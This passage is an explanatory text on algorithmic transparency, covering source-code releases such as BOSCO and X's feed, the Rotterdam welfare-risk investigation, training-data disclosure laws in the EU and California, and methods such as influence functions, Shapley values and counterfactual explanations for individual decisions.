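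The ruling applies only in Spain. FSFE points out that a 2016 French law already treats source code as a government document that officials must release in some circumstances, although French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer asked for the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates, and lost.

An individual applicant would have found it simpler if BOSCO had named the requirement she failed. A widow who read "income above the limit" on her refusal could have replied that the limit did not apply to her. But Civio needed the program because it wanted to find mistakes affecting people who had not complained.

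### Code without weights

Reading code is particularly useful for a program like BOSCO because people wrote its rules. If a program uses a learned model, the line of code that determines the outcome may just multiply the applicant's details by a list of weights and add up the results. Someone who had this line but not the weights would know which details the model used, but not how much each one counted or whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

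The social network X has more than once released code that chooses which posts users see. On 31 March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it published much of the code for its "For You" feed. The system picked about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, used a neural network to predict how the user would respond to each one, and combined those predictions into a score for the post. Twitter withheld the network's weights and training data, its advertising code, and much of its code for dealing with abuse.

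It did, however, publish the numbers for combining the predictions. Part of the formula was:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author engages with) − 369 × P(report) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the post, and the other terms are defined in the same way. A 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with added 0.75 to the score, more than a 100% chance of a like. A 0.2% chance of a report subtracted almost as much. Outsiders could see that conversation counted far more than likes in the formula, but they could not work out which posts the network would rate as likely to start conversations, because that depended on the missing weights.

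Even an incomplete release can reveal something its publisher had not planned to discuss. Readers of Twitter's code found that it boosted paying subscribers and labelled some authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers soon deleted the labels, which they said they had used only to collect statistics.

In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system. The company said it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules. A model based on Grok, xAI's chatbot, now used a person's past activity to predict whether she would like, answer, share, block or report a post. The code showed which actions the model predicted and that the system reduced the scores of repeated posts by the same author. But X withheld the production model's weights and training data, and this time also the numbers for combining the predictions,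 so outsiders could no longer see whether a reply counted for more than a like.

The January 2026 code was more current than the 2023 release but less informative in this respect. Neither release let outsiders confirm that the live feed ran the published code. A researcher who wants to know what the feed promotes would probably learn more by collecting the posts that real users see.

### Is source code necessary or sufficient?

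Joshua Kroll and his co-authors argue in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They call it insufficient partly for practical reasons. The published program may not be the one in use, and even experts overlook mistakes in code. Testing helps, but nobody can test every input to a large program. The electricity example has only eight combinations, but with 20 yes-or-no facts it would have more than a million, and with 60 it would have about a billion billion.

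Reading code also has a theoretical limit. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general method can correctly answer a given question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. In the electricity example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever refuse an eligible pensioner. Take any other program, P, and write a new program that first runs P, ignores its results, and refuses an eligible pensioner once P has finished. If the checker predicts a refusal, P must eventually finish, and if it predicts none, P must run for ever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell whether every program eventually finishes, so the checker cannot exist.

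Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a person can still work out what a particular short program does, as with the five lines above. Software that checks a fixed list of eligibility conditions is much closer to those five lines than to the strange program in the proof, so the theorem is a weak objection to releasing software like BOSCO.

A program's results can also depend on things outside its code. The US government holds an annual visa lottery, and in 2011 it had to cancel the results because, due to a programming error, about 90% of the winners came from the first two days of applications. Reading the code might have exposed that error, but it could not have shown that the officials were honest, because they could have run a fair program repeatedly until it picked the people they wanted.

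The argument that publication is unnecessary relies on cryptography. Roughly, an agency would do the following:

1. Before it sees any applications, it publishes a commitment to its rule. This works like a hash, with a secret random number mixed in so that nobody can find the rule by guessing.
2. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's data.
3. With each decision it provides a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces anyone who checks it that the committed rule and data produced this result, without revealing either.

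This establishes what Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity, which means that the agency used the same rule for everyone and did not change it after seeing who applied. The proofs would also show that the rule produced each decision, which a published hash cannot do. But they would not show that the rule was right, so a version of BOSCO that refused every widow would pass as long as it applied the same rule to everyone.

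The agency could go further and prove that its rule had a particular property, or show the rule privately to a court. But someone would have to think of the property first, and officials who had forgotten that widows qualify would be unlikely to ask for a proof about them. An outsider comparing the code with the regulations might notice the problem.

### Gaming, security and trade secrets

People can exploit published code. Under Twitter's 2023 formula, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so anyone who wanted attention had a reason to provoke people into replying. Kroll and his co-authors mention tax audits, which evaders could more easily avoid if they knew what triggers them. The danger is greatest when people can easily change something the system does not verify. It was small for BOSCO because the criteria were already in public regulations and the program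 had access to tax and social security records.

An organisation that faces gaming can verify more of its information, choose some cases at random or show the code only to auditors. Secrecy can also do harm. If a secret formula rewards people for provoking others, some will still discover this by trial and error, while critics who cannot see the formula will find it harder to get it changed.

The standard reply to the security objection, which goes back to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, is that a system should remain secure even if its enemies know how it works. Many real systems fall short of this, so an agency may have a good reason to delay a release while it finds and fixes flaws, which is different from refusing to release the code at all. Civio points out that while the Spanish government was fighting to keep BOSCO's code secret, it published the code of its contact-tracing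 app, Radar Covid, and invited the public to help improve it.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the Supreme Court's reasoning about copyright depended partly on the government having created BOSCO itself. A company that sells the same software to many customers has more to lose. Public bodies make commercial arguments too. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government of Galicia and its transparency commission refuse to share the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. They argue that they would lose their return on investment if the model were published, and cite unspecified security problems. Civio has appealed to the region's high court.

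Releasing only part of the code can sometimes protect both sides. At the BOSCO hearing, Civio said that if it could not have all the code, it would accept the part that made the decision. This works less well for a learned model, because that part includes the weights, which may be the supplier's most valuable asset. A public body that wants outsiders to be able to inspect such a system should require that access in the purchase contract, since it has the most bargaining power before it buys.

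## Releasing training data and documentation

If BOSCO had been a machine-learning model, Civio could have read all of its code and still not known why it refused widows. The cause would probably have been in its training data. A developer can disclose anything from a few paragraphs about that data on a website to a download of the full dataset.

### Five levels of openness

The least open choice is to publish a written summary of roughly what kinds of data the developer used, how much, and from what period. The invented lender might write that it fitted its scorer to 40,000 loans made between 2012 and 2020, all to homeowners. A reader could then ask why the lender uses the scorer on tenants, but she couldn't check the description against the data. A summary poses almost no risk to privacy or copyright, so developers who object to publishing one tend to do so on commercial grounds.

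A list of sources names the datasets the developer used and the websites it copied from. Outsiders can download the public datasets and, if one has a known fault, such as containing pirated books, ask what the developer did about it. The list needs to include version numbers, because many datasets change. Copyright owners can also use the list to work out whom to sue, and competitors can use it to find data.

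A searchable index lets people search the training data without having a copy of it. A novelist can search for a sentence from her book, and a researcher can check whether the questions in a standard test were included. But anyone can also search for a neighbour's name. The operator can limit the harm by showing only a short passage around each match, though a user could piece together a longer text through repeated searches.

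The full dataset lets an outsider count things she would not have known to search for, such as how many of the lender's past borrowers were under 25. Releasing the full dataset is also the hardest release to reverse, since nobody can recall the copies. Republishing books or articles usually requires permission, and records without names may still identify people if they contain enough other details.

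If the developer also releases the code and weights, an outsider can repeat the training, or leave out some of the data and see how the model changes. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole training, since the Swiss model Apertus needed up to 4,096 graphics processors, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider can then check that the data are genuine by rerunning the training between two checkpoints and seeing whether she gets roughly the same result. Releasing the data, code and weights also gives competitors the whole product.

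A developer can give different people different levels of access. It might publish a summary and let approved researchers run tests on the full dataset in a secure room. This is often the best option for records about private individuals.

### Open weights and fully open models

When a company calls a model "open", it often means only that anyone can download the weights. Outsiders can then run, modify and study the model, but they can't see its training data. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is one such model. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists it among 46 models for which researchers could not find even the summary of training data that EU law requires.

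The developers of a fully open model release its training data and code as well as its weights. Two examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Swisscom (2025), a partner in the Apertus project, announced that the release included the datasets, weights and intermediate checkpoints, under a licence that allows commercial use.

Planning to publish training data affects which data a developer can use. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes how the Apertus team used only datasets with permissive licences and filtered out personal information. If a website had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, the team also removed its pages from older collections, going back to 2013. The team also changed the training to keep the model from memorising long passages.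 A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the team did not score its predictions for about one token in 50.

Even developers of fully open models may publish some parts late. In July 2026, three days after launching Apertus 1.5, the institute still described the new version's code for preparing text data as coming soon.

### The Rotterdam investigation

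From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules. The model calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 from 315 inputs about each person, including age, languages and caseworkers' opinions. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year, sometimes visiting their homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

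Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center, and a city alderman had said on Dutch television that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an investigation that tested those statements. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe sending requests to governments across Europe for nearly two years, but only Rotterdam handed over a model.

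The reporters learned something different from each piece of material. They obtained the source code for training the model early on, and in it they found a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. The city confirmed that it had not used the script.

The documents covered the model's accuracy. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped invent the model card, called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at one of the accuracy charts. The documents also ranked the inputs by importance, and age counted nearly three times as much as the next input. A ranking like this shows that age matters, but not whether the model rates younger or older people as more likely to commit fraud.

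The reporters needed the model file to find that out, and they got it after about a year of negotiation. With it, they could score any person they described. But the people they made up might have been nothing like real welfare recipients, so they also wanted the training data.

The city refused on privacy grounds and instead sent charts showing how each input was distributed. The charts came as a web page, and the reporters found the actual records in the page's code. Rotterdam later said this should not have happened.

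With both the model and the data, the reporters could run experiments. They made two copies of the data, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and left the other facts alone. They then ran the model on both copies and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off as a single Dutch man.

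They compared these results with the scores of the people actually in the data. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things about parents, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other differences between the women and men in the data offset part of the penalty for being a woman.

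The training data alone also showed that young people were underrepresented. Only 52 of about 12,700 people were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model trained on this data gave young people higher scores.

The records did not include labels showing who had been found breaking the rules, and the city would not supply them. Without the labels, the reporters could not check whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, and the city could have replied that some groups break the rules more often. Instead, it accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. The labels might not have settled the matter anyway, because earlier investigations had sometimes targeted whole groups, such as young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood.

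The accidental release put recipients' privacy at risk. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but someone who knew a recipient well could perhaps have recognised her from 315 facts. The reporters restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication. They also generated artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly produced similar results. A city in Rotterdam's position could release the model with artificial records and have an auditor repeat the important tests on the real records, including their labels.

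Disclosure was also slow. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that a full account of the model was published six years after its introduction. By then the city had stopped using the model.

### Tracing an output to its training text

Open data can also help show where a model got a particular output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. The data for the largest of these models comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

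Reading through all that for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on a suffix array, which works like a dictionary. Suppose the entire training text is "the cat sat on the mat". The developers start at each word in turn, take everything from there to the end, and sort the results alphabetically:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
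6. the mat

Now suppose the model writes "the cat slept", which falls alphabetically between entries 5 and 6. The entry that shares the most opening words with it must be one of these two, so the tool only has to check them. Entry 5 shares "the cat" and entry 6 shares "the", so the longest match is "the cat". To find the phrase's place in the list, the tool halves the part left to search with each comparison, so even 4.6 trillion entries take only about 42 steps.

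OLMoTrace uses this method as follows:

1. Starting from each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the training data. It drops runs that cross the end of a sentence, break up a word or sit inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most unusual runs. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long runs and rare words do best. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 runs.
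3. For each run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation, and colours the most relevant ones most strongly.

The first three steps are the slowest part of this process, and they took 4.46 seconds on average on 98 real conversations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, illustrates the results with a short biography of Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". The model may have joined phrases from different pages, or it may have learned each phrase from hundreds of pages.

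The tool helps users check facts. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a training document containing those words, follow the link to the original web page and judge how reliable it was. The tool also matched the line "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to Hobbit fan fiction.

But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output, or as evidence that the output is true. The model might have written the line about an adventure without seeing that piece of fan fiction, because the phrase is common. Many matches are only loosely relevant. When another AI model rated the relevance of the top document for each conversation from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

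Text can also influence an output without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. If a model translated or paraphrased its source, exact matching would presumably work even less well.

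### Influence functions

To say that a document caused an output is to say that the output would have been different without it. The direct test is to delete the document, train the model again and compare. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without the retraining. The formula is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

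In this formula, z is the training example, t is the output and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. H is the Hessian, a table of how those rates change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. The formula combines the training example's effect on the weights with the effect of that change on the output, after correcting for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. If I is negative, counting the example more heavily in training would lower the loss on t, making that output more likely. Removing the example from a training set of n examples would change the loss on t by roughly −I/n.

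The formula is easiest to check on a model with only one weight. Suppose the model predicts the same number, θ, every time, and the loss is half the squared error. Training on 100 numbers that average 50 gives θ = 50. One of the 100 is a 90, and we want to know how it affected the model's loss on a new case whose true value is 60. The gradient is θ minus the true value, so it is −40 for the 90 and −10 for the 60, and H is 1. Then

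I = −(−10) × 1 × (−40) = −400,

and removing the 90 should raise the loss by about 400/100 = 4. Retraining confirms this. The average of the remaining 99 numbers is 49.6, and the loss on the new case rises from 50 to 54.1.

For a language model with 32 billion weights, the size of the largest that OLMoTrace covers, the formula would require a Hessian with about 10²¹ entries and gradients for billions of documents. Liu and colleagues call this intractable, so they matched text instead. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the training loss, which is rarely true of large models.

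Researchers have developed approximations that need less computing power. *TRAK* (2023) tested one by training an existing language model further on a set of abstracts and noting which facts the model got right only afterwards. The method then had to find the abstracts that stated each new fact. The test is sensible but limited, because an abstract can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from, so a method could do well merely by finding similar text. Deleting the chosen abstracts and retraining the model would be more convincing, but only people with the full data and enough computing power can do that.

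### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026.

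The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a developer must include in its summary. The developer gives a very broad size range for each type of data, names its large public datasets, and describes what it collected from the web, from users and from other AI models. It also has to say which crawlers it used and how it respected opt-outs. It can keep the exact mix of data secret and needs to reveal little about data it licensed, because the copyright owners already know about those deals. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but will not check whether particular works were in the data.

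The requirement that matters most to website owners is ambiguous. In a footnote, the Commission asks for a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected, or the top 5% or 1,000 domains for small companies. In the main text, it asks for this list in "summarised narrative form". A developer that would rather not name websites can cite the main text.

Companies were slow to comply. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four developers, all small or open-source, had published summaries. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised the newer summaries as vague and hard to find. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not say which version,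 and none named the sites they had crawled themselves. The lab has since found 80 summaries. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### Two disclosures compared

OpenAI and the Swiss institute filled in the same EU form for models they launched within two months of each other.

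| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, without a version; describes the rest in general terms | Names 18, with links and licences, and links to a full list |
| Which websites? | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | No list, but outsiders can search the datasets |
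| Which crawler? | GPTBot | Ticks "yes" and gives no details |
| Data from users? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT, subject to opt-outs | No |
| AI-generated data? | Yes, partly from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Ticks "yes" and gives no details |

The owner of a small news site might want to know whether either model learned from her articles. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "general-interest sites" among the sources, which might include hers. It also says she can block GPTBot in future by adding an instruction to her site. The Swiss summary is less helpful about crawlers, but she can download the datasets it names and look for her articles, although she would need help to search 17 trillion tokens.

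The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries for transparency, which includes how clear and complete they are, and for usefulness to the people who might act on them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method. The summary for GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while the one for Apertus 1.5 gets B+ and A+. The gap in usefulness seems fair, but the grades are sensitive to single sections. In August, the lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) had given Apertus 1.5 a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, largely because the institute left out details of its crawlers.

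### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the developer. Section 3111 of California's Civil Code requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose.
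3. The number of data points, which can be a range.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. How and why the developer cleaned or modified them.
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting.
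11. When the developer first used them.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

An earlier draft of the law would have required a description of each dataset. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, notes that legislators replaced this with a less burdensome "high-level summary", partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm doubts that one summary of all the datasets meets the law's purpose.

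OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers every system the company offers in the state in a few short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and staff, and synthetic data as sources. It touches on most of the twelve items in Section 3111, but any of its answers would be hard to act on. OpenAI disclosed a good deal more on the EU form.

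The dates in the two documents also differ. OpenAI says in the California document that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU document it gives the period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026. Both could be true if the older pages came from someone else's archive, but a reader can't tell whether they did.

Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law just before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Its main constitutional arguments are that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, and that making it describe its data is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that it is asking for ordinary product facts that help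 customers choose between systems, and that courts have long given states more freedom to require such disclosures.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had made broad claims about the data's importance without identifying a specific harm. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision as of 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

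According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its appeal that competitors could use even an incomplete description of its data sources to work out which data to gather. This objection would be serious if the law required a full list of sources, but it is much weaker against summaries as general as the ones companies have posted. xAI's own summary describes its sources in similarly broad groups. However, the law's wording allows California to demand more, and one appeal judge asked the state's lawyer where that power would end.

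### Model cards and datasheets

Researchers had proposed standard forms for documenting AI before governments required any. The model card, proposed in 2019, has nine sections: basic details, intended use, groups and conditions that might affect performance, performance measures, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. To break down its results by group, the invented lender would report how often the scorer wrongly refuses recent movers as well as how often it is wrong overall.

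Datasheets serve the same purpose for data. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors proposed them in 2018, inspired by the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer several dozen questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should and shouldn't use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One question is whether the sample represents the larger population. To answer it honestly, Rotterdam's staff would have had to disclose that their data included only 52 people under 27.

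Nobody has to fill in these forms well. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers were most likely to complete the section on training. They most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, so many cards help readers use a model without giving them enough information to decide whether they should.

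The largest AI companies now publish much longer documents called system cards with their main models. These can run to hundreds of pages on capabilities and safety tests, but they usually include little about training data.

### Public registers

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022. Britain's central government departments must complete a standard form for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. The form covers who is responsible for the tool, why the department uses it, what data it relies on, how staff oversee it, and what risks the department has identified.

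A register can show whether a system exists, which people need to know before they can ask anything else about it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, auditors who examined Rotterdam's model in 2021 found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. A register entry would have shown them that the city was scoring people, though they would still have had to ask about their own cases.

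Public registers only work if officials add their systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the central government and found only 5% of them in the national register. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported that departments had published just 33 records by January 2025. A nearly empty register may be worse than none, since readers could conclude that the government uses few algorithms.

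### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure by companies that build general-purpose models is an index led by researchers at Stanford. It lists 100 items, such as where a company's data came from and how much computing power it used, and gives the company one point for each item it discloses. The team first scored ten companies in 2023, using public information, and let them dispute the results. For the 2024 edition, companies prepared reports for the team, and some included information they had never made public.

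*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens when people use their models. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect any change in behaviour. But among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral, which fell furthest, were then among the best-known Western publishers of open weights.

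## Explaining an individual decision

Even if a lender releases everything, a refused applicant has to work out for herself why she was refused unless the lender explains it. For the invented scorer, the lender can explain a decision by hand, using small versions of the calculations that software performs on models with hundreds of inputs.

### Dividing up the shortfall

To say how many points each input cost the applicant, the lender first has to choose whom to compare her with. Suppose its average applicant earns 38 thousand, has 0.4 missed payments and has lived at the same address for six years. This average applicant scores 40 + 38 − 6 + 12 = 84, and the refused applicant's 61 is 23 points lower. To get each input's contribution, the lender takes the difference between her figure and the average, and multiplies it by the input's weight:

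| Input | Her figure | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 32 | 38 | 1 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −15 | −9 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 2 | −8 |
| Total | | | | −23 |

The three contributions account for the whole shortfall. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French study of explanation methods for insurers, shows that in any linear model the contributions add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction.

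The missed payment lowers her score by 9 points here, although the formula subtracts 15 for it. Both figures are correct because they use different comparisons. She loses 15 points compared with someone who missed no payments, but the average applicant loses 6 points for missed payments, so hers puts her only 9 points behind that applicant. The sentence "your missed payment lowered your score by 9 points" in a letter would mislead her unless the letter also named the comparison.

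### Shapley values

This division is easy because the formula adds its inputs together. Many learned models do not, and the best-known method for dividing up their outputs comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should share what they earn together, when each may contribute more alongside some colleagues than others. He proposed imagining the members joining one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging this over every possible order of joining.

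In a scoring model, the inputs are the members. Let v(S) be the score one would expect the applicant to get if one knew only the inputs in the set S. When one knows nothing about her, v is 84, and when one knows everything, it is 61. The Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than j. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second bracket is how much the expected score changes when one learns the value of j after those in S.

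The credit scorer has three inputs, which can be revealed in six orders. Learning the applicant's income first lowers the expected score from 84 to 78. Learning about the missed payment then lowers it to 69, and learning the address lowers it to 61. In the reverse order, the score falls to 76, then 67, then 61. Either way, income takes off 6 points, the missed payment 9 and the address 8. The other four orders give the same changes, so the averages are −6, −9 and −8, as in the table.

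*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for every linear model with independent inputs. In such a model, learning input j always changes the expected score by

βⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ]),

which is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. This amount does not depend on which inputs one already knows, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged.

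The proof needs both conditions. To see why the model has to be linear, suppose the lender took an extra 10 points from anyone who had both missed a payment and moved within the past three years. If we start with someone who had done neither and add the applicant's two facts one at a time, the score loses these 10 points only when the second fact is added. Each fact comes second in half the orders, so each is assigned 5 points of the loss. This equal split is a sensible convention, but nothing in the lender's rule makes it more correct than any other.

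Inputs are independent when knowing one doesn't help you predict the others. Suppose instead that people on lower incomes tend to have moved more recently. Someone who knew only that the applicant earned 32 thousand might then expect her to have lived at her address for 4.5 years instead of six. If income came first, it would take off 9 points and the address would take off 5. If the address came first, someone who knew only that she had lived there for two years might expect her to earn 34 thousand, so the address would take off 12 points and income 2. Averaged over the two orders, income takes off 5.5 points and the address 8.5, even though the formula has not changed.

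An analyst can avoid this by filling in each unknown input from the whole population of applicants, ignoring the connections between inputs. That restores −6 and −8. But with a more complicated model, the software may score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at her address for 30 years. Specialists disagree about which approach is better, so anyone who reports Shapley values should state which one they used.

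Shapley values are popular partly because they have a mathematical guarantee. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) explains that they are the only way to divide a prediction among its inputs that has all of a short list of desirable properties. For example, the contributions add up to the prediction, and if a model changes so that an input matters more, that input's contribution doesn't fall.

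Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow because a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion sets of inputs to consider. SHAP, a popular software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead estimates the values from a sample of those sets or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### Reason codes and American refusal notices

American lenders were using applicants' scores to explain decisions long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning. The lender ranks the inputs by how many points the applicant lost on each and reports the top few as reason codes, which are stock phrases such as "length of residence".

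Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as amended in 1976, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, its notice (an "adverse-action notice") must either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. However, according to the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. If the lender used a credit score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the key factors behind it.

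The commentary allows lenders to choose between baselines. One is the average of all applicants, which would give the refused applicant's reasons in the order missed payments, address, income. Another is the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that group averages an income of 30 thousand, 0.6 missed payments and 4.5 years at their address, for a score of 70. Compared with them, she loses 6 points for the missed payment and 5 for the address but gains 2 for income, so income would no longer be listed as a reason. A lender could therefore choose a baseline that leaves out a reason it would rather not give.

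### Choosing a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation does not need a baseline, because it compares the applicant with the pass mark. She is 9 points short, and any one of three changes would be enough:

- An income of 41 thousand: 40 + 41 − 15 + 4 = 70.
- No missed payment: 40 + 32 + 4 = 76.
- 6.5 years at her address: 40 + 32 − 15 + 13 = 70.

She would also score 70 with a combination of changes, such as an income of 36 thousand and 4.5 years at her address. There are infinitely many such combinations, so the lender has to choose which to tell her about.

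In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed looking for the smallest change that would produce a different outcome. This requires a way to compare thousands of euros with years. They suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results:

distance = Σ |change in input j| / typical variation in input j

Suppose incomes typically vary by 10 thousand and time at an address by three years. The extra income is then a change of 9/10 = 0.9, and the extra time is a change of 4.5/3 = 1.5, so the lender would tell her about income, the smaller change. They measured typical variation as the median distance from the median. If more than half of applicants have no missed payments, the typical variation in missed payments is zero, and the formula can't divide by it. The lender would then have to set that number by hand,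 and its choice could change the advice.

A suggestion should also be plausible, meaning that it describes someone who could exist. If a model treats age and work experience as separate inputs, a 25-year-old might receive an explanation that she would have passed with 15 years in her profession. Software can reduce this problem by searching only for changes that make her resemble real applicants in the training data.

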